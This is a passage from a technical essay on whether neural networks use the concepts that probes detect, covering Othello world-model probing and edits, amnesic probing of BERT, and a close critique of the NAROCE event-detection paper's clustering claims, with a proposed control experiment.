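They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25 percent on the untrained network.

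To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and applied gradient descent on the non-linear probe to change the colour of one disc in the embeddings. They compared the altered board's N legal moves with the model's top N predictions and counted the moves that the model wrongly included or left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. For another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game can produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never seen a game that led to these boards, so it could not have been recalling their legal moves.

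Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of their labels. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Black is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a linear probe can't undo this reversal. Linear probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with about 75 percent with black and white.

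The new probes also made editing simpler. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction at each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Shifting the model's representation of a square towards "empty" cut it from 2.73 to 0.02.

Both teams compared their edits with no edit, not with edits in random directions. The results are still strong evidence that the model uses the board, because a random edit, even a disruptive one, would be very unlikely to produce an almost perfect list of the legal moves on one particular altered board.

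The model may not rely only on its internal representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game, the right legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

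### Boards that probes can read but edits can't change

Several teams have re-examined the Othello result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes work even on a one-layer model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models learned very similar board features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a stricter baseline, a record of who played on each square and when, ignoring any later changes in disc colour. In that comparison, the evidence for a learned board was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

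In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained the same kind of transformer on standard Othello and three simpler versions. In two of the simpler versions, players could place a disc next to any of their own discs, and in two, discs never changed colour. The table gives the share of a simple guesser's errors that a linear probe eliminates, first using the raw moves and then using the model. The edit score measures the effect of linear edits like those above, from −1 if the predictions still match the original board to +1 if they match the edited one.

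| Game | Probe on raw moves | Probe on the model | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The boards that probes read most accurately were the hardest to edit. In the last game, the discs always form the same checkerboard, so a square's position determines the colour of any disc on it. Probes read the board perfectly even from an untrained network, and the model did not need to represent colour separately from position.

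The third game is harder to interpret because its legal moves do depend on colour. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to produce a whole embedding from a description of the board, and replaced the model's own embedding with the output. When they fitted this network to a single point in the game, its edits succeeded, scoring +0.86. So the model could respond to a changed board, but the probe's directions didn't provide a way to change it. A failed edit is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one.

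### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared the information probes can extract from a model with the information the model relies on. They used INLP to remove each of six grammatical properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often BERT predicted the right word. In the main test, the word was visible in the input, so BERT's accuracy before removal was 94 percent.

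| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Always guessing the most common class (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
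| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe identified where phrases began and ended far more accurately than chance, but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to measure a correlation well, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that later layers don't necessarily use information that a probe can detect accurately.

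Phrase boundaries may matter earlier in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing phrase boundaries from the last layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing them from some middle layers lowered it more. Removing information at one layer tests only whether the network uses it after that layer.

The large drops in the table are less reliable than they look. For grammatical relations, INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional embeddings, which left little information of any kind. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

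Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With INLP, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of them, so those results were no evidence of use. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions. Removing that many at random left accuracy at about 94 percent, while targeted removal lowered it clearly:

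| Property removed | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

BERT does seem to use all three properties, but much less than the first experiment suggested.

### Does the concept carry over to new tasks?

A model might use a concept only for the task it learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this by training models further on new tasks. For Othello, they gave every possible board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model on a small sample, and checked its answers for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the model relies on the board, two games that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and games that lead to different boards should often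 get different ones.

On scales where 1 is perfect, the Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones. A copy with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves gave the transformer no advantage on tasks that depended only on the board. Some other architectures benefited in part. For example, a simple recurrent network improved from 0.23 to 0.63 at treating identical boards alike but became worse at distinguishing different ones.

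Vafa and colleagues' second example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Under Newton's law, the force on a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output this force, then used a program to search for a formula that fit its outputs. The program found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

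The Othello edits showed that information about the board affects the predicted moves, and these results are consistent with that. They challenge the further inference that the model has a general concept of the board. Similarly, an alarm's network might respond correctly to every edit to its representation of washing, yet be no easier than an untrained network to train to report how long people wash. However, a poor result after further training doesn't prove that the original embeddings lacked the concept, because training changes the weights and the result may also reflect how the model learns from a few examples.

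*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with planets to how the model's input was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated at first. Even after training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors only roughly (R² of 0.86), and a model can't compute gravity without accurate distances.

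Liu and colleagues trained new models on simplified orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the inputs. What the models encoded then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions the model can see | Force (R²) | Shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the model apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, and its predictions were better than those of the model that encoded force. Newton's law appeared only when the designers restricted the input, so this is stronger evidence that transformers in general can learn the law than that the original model did.

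The evidence for a Newtonian model also comes only from a probe. For short time steps, the force per unit of mass is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. A model that holds the previous and current positions and accurately predicts the next one therefore contains the direction of the force in nearly linear form, whether or not it uses force to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues didn't report edits that would settle whether the model uses force.

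A different reply is that the critics ask for too much. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) distinguishes using a model of the world from being able to acquire a new one. On this view, the Othello transformer does use a representation of the board, and its failure to learn other tasks quickly doesn't change that. But calling the representation a "world model" doesn't establish any broader understanding. This seems the right reading of both sets of experiments.

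### What can go wrong with an edit

An edit can produce an embedding that no real input would produce. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) studies how BERT chooses between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". Changing the subject from singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence about boys, but removing grammatical number corresponds to no real sentence, because every English subject is singular or plural. Similarly, the point (2, 2) in the washing example is neither washing nor typing, so a monitor's response to it may be poor evidence of how the monitor treats either activity.

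Canby and colleagues used separate probes to measure whether an edit fully changed its target (completeness) and left another property alone (selectivity). In the last layer, AlterRep scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. INLP, which uses the same classifiers to remove the concept, scored 0.33 and 0.78. Part of the gap may come from the measuring probes, which were not trained on embeddings without grammatical number. Gradient-based edits did better than AlterRep in the first nine layers, and no method was reliable in every layer.

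Later layers can also restore what an edit has changed. In one example from Li and colleagues, a disc they had flipped returned to its old colour one layer later, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit in the following layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers, perhaps because the model still had access to information from earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares these layers to scratch paper on which the model builds and uses the board at the same time. Brodjian and colleagues succeeded with a single edit, but only around the middle of the network. By the sixth of eight layers it was too late, because the model was already computing its moves.

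A model may compensate when a concept is removed from one layer. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. If an edit doesn't change the output, the model may have used another source of the same information.

Correlated concepts cause the opposite error, where an edit changes the output by altering a different concept. The subject of a sentence and the noun nearest the verb are often both singular or both plural, so a probe for the subject's number may partly track the other noun's, and an edit based on that probe will change both. Similarly, if a probe for washing relies partly on traces of a recent flush, an edit meant to remove washing will also weaken those traces, and the alarm may change even if the monitor ignores washing. Comparing with edits along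 random directions doesn't rule this out, because those edits are unlikely to affect either concept.

A researcher can reduce the problem by training the probe on recordings in which washing is equally common with and without a recent flush. They can also replace the embedding of a washing window with that of a real typing window, as Huang and Chang did with their images. This guarantees a realistic embedding for that window, but it also carries over everything else about the typing recording, including the noise of the room. The researcher would therefore need a control that swaps in a washing window from the same room as the typing.

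## An encoder trained on complex-event labels: one claim examined

The hygiene alarm comes from a benchmark that Han and colleagues built to test NAROCE, a system that detects complex events as sensor data arrive. One part of NAROCE, the sensor adapter, produces an embedding of 128 numbers for each window of data. According to the paper, the adapter learned only from event labels, yet its embeddings form clear groups that match nine everyday activities. The published scores support the claim that the groups exist. But activity labels had shaped the adapter's inputs before its training began, so the event labels may have contributed little to the groups.

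### Recordings assembled from short clips

Han and colleagues assembled this benchmark's synthetic five-minute recordings from 2.5-second clips, each of which pairs a sound with a motion. The sounds come mostly from two public collections of labelled recordings. The motion data come from smartwatches worn by 51 people, who performed 18 activities for three minutes each. A "washing" clip combines the sound of running water with the motion of somebody standing still. A "flushing" clip uses the same type of motion, so only the sound can distinguish the two. The same is true of "sitting" and "clicking" clips.

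A simulator chooses the order of the clips. A visit to the restroom, for example, consists of walking, sitting, flushing and walking again, with a chance of washing before or after, and each step has a random length. Programs for the ten rules then label the sequence:

| Event | What triggers it | Training recordings with the event (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hygiene violation at work | Starting work after the restroom without a 20-second wash | 15.9 |
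| Hygiene violation at a meal | Starting a meal without a 20-second wash in the previous two minutes | 30.6 |
| Too little brushing | Brushing teeth for less than two minutes, allowing a 10-second pause | 20.4 |
| Routine | Brushing, then eating and drinking in either order | 11.9 |
| Work, then a break | Sitting, then typing or clicking, then walking | 13.8 |
| Enough washing | Washing for 30 seconds without a break | 11.8 |
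| Enough brushing | Two minutes of brushing in total | 13.0 |
| Rest after a meal | At least three minutes between eating and working | 7.4 |
| Active typing | At least three bouts of typing within 60 seconds | 8.1 |
| Start of focused work | Five clicks after sitting down and before walking | 19.4 |

Each of the 120 windows in a recording has ten labels, one per event. The percentages add up to 152, so an average recording contains about 1.5 kinds of event, and nearly all of its 1,200 labels are 0.

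### How NAROCE learns

In Stage 0, the upstream supervision, an encoder learns from 1,000 clips labelled by activity. Two existing networks, one for sound and one for motion, first process each clip. The new part of the encoder combines their outputs into 128 numbers, and a small classifier uses these to predict the activity. The researchers then discard the classifier and freeze the encoder.

Stage 1 uses no sensor data. GPT-4o, a language model, writes ten simulator programs for each rule, and the programs generate sequences of activity names, such as "walk, sit, flush, wash". The researchers label 40,000 of these sequences using the true rules. Each activity name gets its own vector of 128 numbers, which the system learns together with a network called the reasoner. The reasoner reads the vectors in order and outputs the events. It uses Mamba, an architecture that updates a fixed-size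 memory at each step.

In Stage 2, the researchers freeze the reasoner and replace the vectors for activity names with the output of the sensor adapter. The adapter, a smaller Mamba network, learns to convert the frozen encoder's output for each window into input the reasoner can use. It is trained on 2,000 to 10,000 sensor recordings with event labels. In Stage 3, the researchers unfreeze the reasoner and train it together with the adapter for ten more passes through the same recordings.

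### The plot and the scores

Han and colleagues ran labelled clips through the trained adapter and drew a t-SNE plot of its embeddings, coloured by activity. The nine colours form clearly separate groups. Since t-SNE can exaggerate such gaps, the scores are better evidence:

| Event-labelled recordings used in training | Clips | Adjusted Rand index | Normalised mutual information | Linear probe accuracy |
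|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Training | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.994 |
| 2,000 | Test | 0.900 | 0.935 | 0.956 |
| 4,000 | Training | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.997 |
| 4,000 | Test | 0.903 | 0.943 | 0.967 |

All the scores are high, but they are lower on the test clips, whose motion data come from people left out of training. Leaving those people out doesn't automatically keep the test sounds out of training, because the sounds come from other collections, unrelated to the people wearing the watches.

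Han and colleagues interpret the higher test scores of the 4,000-recording model as better generalisation. But the adjusted Rand index (ARI) improved by only 0.003, and the paper gives no range across training runs for these scores, so the difference may be noise. The groups were already so clear with 2,000 recordings that doubling the number left little room to improve, so the small gain is weak evidence against the event labels being the main source of the groups.

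The paper doesn't explain how the researchers computed the clusters. An ARI of 0.903 would be strong evidence of organisation if it came from k-means with nine clusters on the full embeddings. It would be much weaker if they clustered the points in the t-SNE plot or used the activity labels to choose the settings.

The two clustering scores also hint at how the mistakes are distributed. Assuming nine equally common activities and nine clusters, an ARI of 0.903 would correspond to a normalised mutual information of about 0.88 if the mistakes were spread evenly over all the activities, and about 0.94 if they all mixed up a single pair. The published value is 0.943, so the adapter may group most activities almost perfectly and partly merge one or two pairs. Scores for each activity would show whether this is so and which pairs are merged.

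### What the adapter started with

The adapter takes its input from an encoder trained to distinguish the same nine activities, rather than from raw sensor data, so the claim about event labels covers only Stages 1 to 3. Han and colleagues chose activity labels for Stage 0 partly to be fair to the comparison systems that apply the true rules, because those systems need accurate activity names. They add that they could also have used an encoder trained without labels.

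The most relevant comparison in the paper is with a classifier that predicts activities from the encoder's output. That classifier is right 95.0 percent of the time on test clips, and the linear probe on the adapter is right 96.7 percent. The two classifiers are of different types, so the 1.7-point gap may not reflect any improvement by the adapter. Nearly all the information the probe found was already available in the encoder's output.

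This accuracy can also be put on the scale of the clustering scores. Suppose that a classifier gets a share a of nine equally common activities right and spreads its errors evenly over the other eight. If its predictions count as clusters, then for a large number of clips

ARI = (a² + (1 − a)²/8 − 1/9) / (8/9).

For a = 0.95, this gives 0.89. If all the errors confuse one pair of activities, the result is 0.91. The adapter's score of 0.903 lies between the two. An adapter that only passed on what the encoder had learned could produce a score like the published one. The calculation doesn't prove that k-means would find the same groups in the encoder's output, because a classifier can separate groups that k-means misses.

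Stage 1 also helps by specifying that there are nine activities and training a reasoner that takes a particular vector as input for each. It doesn't provide examples of what washing sounds like, because the activity names are not attached to any sensor data. If the encoder had already sorted the clips perfectly, the adapter would only have to match nine groups of clips to nine vectors. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to do this, so choosing the right one takes about 18.5 bits. With enough varied recordings, the event labels can identify the right match, because the ten rules together give each activity a different role. For example, only washing can trigger the 30-second event, and only typing can trigger the event for three bouts of typing.

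The published scores don't measure this matching. The adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information stay the same if the clusters for washing and typing are swapped, and a probe learns its own mapping from groups to names. The scores therefore measure mainly what the activity labels could have supplied in Stage 0. How well the system detects events is better evidence of what it learned from the event labels.

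Even there, the contribution looks small. Han and colleagues gave the Stage 1 reasoner the activity names that the classifier had predicted, which involves no training on event-labelled sensor data. This setup had a macro-F1 score of 0.78 on five-minute recordings, compared with 0.79 for the full system in another of the paper's tests. The gap was somewhat wider on 30-minute recordings, where the reasoner scored 0.47 and the full system 0.51.

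Saying that the adapter preserved the activity groups and aligned them with the reasoner is therefore more accurate than saying that event labels created them. One of the paper's headings also uses the word "preserves". Engineers can still use the result to connect an encoder to a reasoner without labelling the activities in long recordings.

The paper gives no clustering scores for the encoder's own output, an adapter with random weights, or a model trained from raw sensor data on event labels alone, though these comparisons could have shown more. Its "end-to-end" baselines all start from the same frozen encoder. In one test, the researchers skipped Stage 1 and trained the adapter and reasoner from scratch on 4,000 event-labelled recordings. The F1 score on five-minute recordings fell from 0.76 to 0.67, but they did not report how the adapter's embeddings clustered.

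### Learning concepts through a known rule

Other systems learn without an activity-labelled encoder but rely on a known rule. In *Neuroplex* (Xing, Garcia and colleagues, 2020), the researchers write the event rules as a program, use it to label random symbol sequences, and train a small recurrent network to imitate the program. They then freeze this network and put an untrained perception network in front of it. The perception network outputs a probability for each concept and learns only from how often each event occurs.

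An additional loss term encourages the perception network to choose one concept at a time. For concept probabilities p₁ to p_m, this "semantic loss" is

L = −log Σ_i p_i Π_{j≠i} (1 − p_j).

With two concepts, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.02. The loss is lower for a definite answer, whether or not that answer is right.

The table shows how often the perception network identified the concept in a single image or clip. The last column is for the same kind of network trained directly on concept labels.

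| Data | Neuroplex (%) | Without the semantic loss (%) | Without the rule (%) | With concept labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten handwritten digits | 98.87 | 70.55 | 10.09 | 99.2 |
| Nine household sounds | 89.44 | 84.93 | 0.22 | 91.14 |
| Six nursing activities | 77.59 | not given | 1.72 | about 80 |

Given the rule, the system learned the concepts almost as well from event labels as from concept labels. This is stronger evidence than the NAROCE scores that a network can learn to recognise concepts from event labels, because the perception network started with random weights. But the designers had specified how many concepts there were and how they combined.

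The digits are also an example of wrong concepts behind mostly right labels. Without the semantic loss, the network misread 29 percent of the digits, yet 96 percent of its event counts were correct. Presumably, it could output a mix of several digits that still led the frozen network to the right count. The theory of reasoning shortcuts allows for such solutions.

On the nursing data, the network got every event count right but 22 percent of the activities wrong. This may not be the even clearer case it appears to be, because Xing and colleagues built the event recordings from training clips and tested the activities on held-out clips. The network may have recognised the training clips correctly and made more mistakes on new ones.

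The scores without the rule are hard to interpret. A score of 0.22 percent is suspiciously low, because guessing at random among nine sounds would be right about 11 percent of the time. The network may have separated the sounds but assigned them to different outputs than the researchers expected, since nothing in its training attached a name to any output. It may also have kept choosing one rare sound. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to find the best match between outputs and sounds before scoring them.

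### One yes-or-no label for 600 images

Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Reason*, set a similar problem with even less information in each label. Their system receives a rule and sequences of images of digits or clothes. Each sequence is labeled only as obeying the rule or not, and the individual images have no labels. The rules are in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "every A is eventually followed by B".

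To learn by gradient descent, the system has to represent truth as a matter of degree between 0 and 1. The researchers compared three ways to do this. Product semantics multiplies the values of two statements joined by "and", Gödel semantics takes the lower value, and Łukasiewicz semantics adds the values, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with 0.

The choice of semantics affects how much the system can learn from a mistake. Suppose a rule requires something to hold in three steps, and the network assigns them values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Product semantics gives 0.36, and raising any of the three values would increase the result. Gödel semantics gives 0.5, and only raising the last value would increase it, so training would adjust the network's output for that step alone. If all three values were 0.6, Łukasiewicz semantics would give 0, and a small change to any of them would make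 no difference.

| Classes of image | Product: images right (%) | Product: sequences right (%) | Gödel: images right (%) | Gödel: sequences right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 4 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 90.0 |
| 6 | 93.3 | 97.0 | 32.1 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 89.2 | 96.0 | 19.9 | 86.2 |

Product semantics also worked on much longer sequences. In one test with eight classes, a single yes-or-no label covered 200 steps with three images each, and the system identified 95.6 percent of the images. So sparse labels alone are not an obstacle if the system has the rule.

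In the bottom row for Gödel semantics, the system mostly failed to learn, rather than finding a reasoning shortcut. It got 86 percent of the sequences right but only 20 percent of the images. When most sequences have the same label, a system can score well on them by nearly always giving that answer. In the tests on longer sequences, where the researchers had tried to balance the labels, the Gödel version with eight classes got only 50 to 57 percent of the sequences right. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the result.

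They also tested versions in which an ordinary network replaced the rule and had to learn it from the labels. With eight classes, these versions identified only about 15 to 21 percent of the images in the tests on short sequences, where chance is 12.5 percent. They conclude that these versions failed to learn the concepts, which seems right for eight classes.

With two classes, the conclusion is doubtful. In one test, a version with a transformer in place of the rule classified 99.3 percent of the sequences correctly but only 70.5 percent of the images. The transformer received only the perception network's two numbers for each image, so these must have differed between the two digits almost every time. An image output counted as correct only if it had the right name. If the two names were correct in seven of the ten training runs and swapped in the other three, the average would be about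 70 percent. This is a guess, because the paper gives only the average. If it is right, sequence labels alone may have led the network to separate the two digits, with the swapped names counted as errors. Even this would not show that the labels created the distinction, because the digits already look different.

### Finding actions in cooking videos

Cooking videos offer a test without a known rule. Ding and Yao (2021), in *Temporal Action Segmentation with High-level Complex Activity Labels*, used videos of 52 people preparing ten kinds of breakfast, such as coffee or pancakes. Each video was labeled only with the breakfast being prepared. They aimed to find the 48 actions that make up the videos, such as taking a cup or pouring milk.

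The model learns 50 prototype vectors. For each frame of a video, it measures the distance to every prototype and converts the distances into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for nearer prototypes. It adds up each prototype's shares over the whole video and uses the 50 totals to help predict which breakfast the video shows. After training, each frame is assigned to its nearest prototype.

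The prototypes have no names, so the researchers use an algorithm that pairs them with actions to get as many frames right as possible. If they match separately for each breakfast, the same prototype can count as "pour milk" in one and "stir dough" in another, and the model gets 53.1 percent of the frames right. If each prototype has to keep one name across all the videos, the model gets 19.2 percent right. Averaging accuracy over the 48 actions, so that common ones don't dominate, gives 8.4 percent.

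Much of the 53.1 percent accuracy also came from processing after training. Ding and Yao smoothed the shares over time and assumed that the actions in each breakfast follow a fixed order. Without these steps, accuracy was 28.9 percent.

Some of the prototypes made sense. In videos of fruit salad, the most active one matched "cut fruit". But in videos of fried eggs, the most active one matched "fry pancake", even though fried eggs and pancakes have different labels. Frying looks much the same in both, and other parts of the videos may have been enough to tell them apart.

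This experiment also relied indirectly on action labels, because the model's input came from I3D, a network that other researchers had trained on short, labeled video clips. With hand-designed motion features instead, accuracy under the stricter matching fell from 19.2 to about 11 percent. Real videos with 48 actions are much harder than clips of nine activities, so these results are little evidence of how NAROCE would do without its activity labels, but they show that high-level labels alone can leave most of the concepts unidentified.

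### The missing experiment

A researcher could test what the event labels contribute to NAROCE's groups by training four versions of the system on the same event-labelled recordings. Two would use the published encoder, and two would use an encoder that has never had activity labels. The second encoder could learn by recognising altered copies of the same window, provided that its sound and motion networks had also learned without activity labels. In each pair, one version would have a reasoner trained on activity names, and the other would learn the rules from the event labels alone.

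The researcher would then cluster the embeddings of the same test clips at three points: the encoder's output, the adapter's output before training, and the adapter's output after training. The clips should come from people and sound recordings not used in training. To make the scores comparable, the researcher would run k-means with nine clusters on the full embeddings, repeating it from several starting points. The researcher should also report results for each activity, after finding the best match between clusters and activities.

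Another control would give the adapter the same amount of training but pair each recording with the event labels of another recording, so the labels would no longer correspond to anything in the data. If activity groups still became clearer, the event labels could not be the reason.

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The published encoder's output already groups as well as the trained adapter's | Training on event labels preserved groups that came from activity labels |
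| With the label-free encoder, groups appear only if the reasoner has learned from activity names | Event labels can organise the embeddings, but only with a reasoner that already distinguishes the activities |
| With neither source of help, training on the true event labels produces clearer groups than the encoder's output, an untrained adapter or mismatched labels | Event labels alone created activity groups |
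| With neither source of help, the system detects events well but its embeddings don't group by activity | The system can do the task with a different organisation |
| With neither source of help, it detects events badly | The test says little about the labels, because the system hasn't learned the task |

The first result seems the most likely for the published system, because a classifier can already identify the activities well from the encoder. Checking it would only require clustering the encoder's output, with no new training. Only the third result would support the strong reading of the claim. Getting that result may require far more than 4,000 recordings, since skipping Stage 1 made event detection clearly worse even with the activity-labelled encoder.

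Only two events, the routine and the rest after a meal, distinguish eating from drinking. A researcher could therefore test cause and effect more precisely by deleting the labels for those two events and retraining the label-free version on the same recordings. The other eight rules would still require the system to distinguish all the other activities. If eating and drinking then moved closer together while the other activities stayed apart, the deleted labels must have been keeping them separate. If nothing changed, the separation probably came from the sound and motion in the clips.
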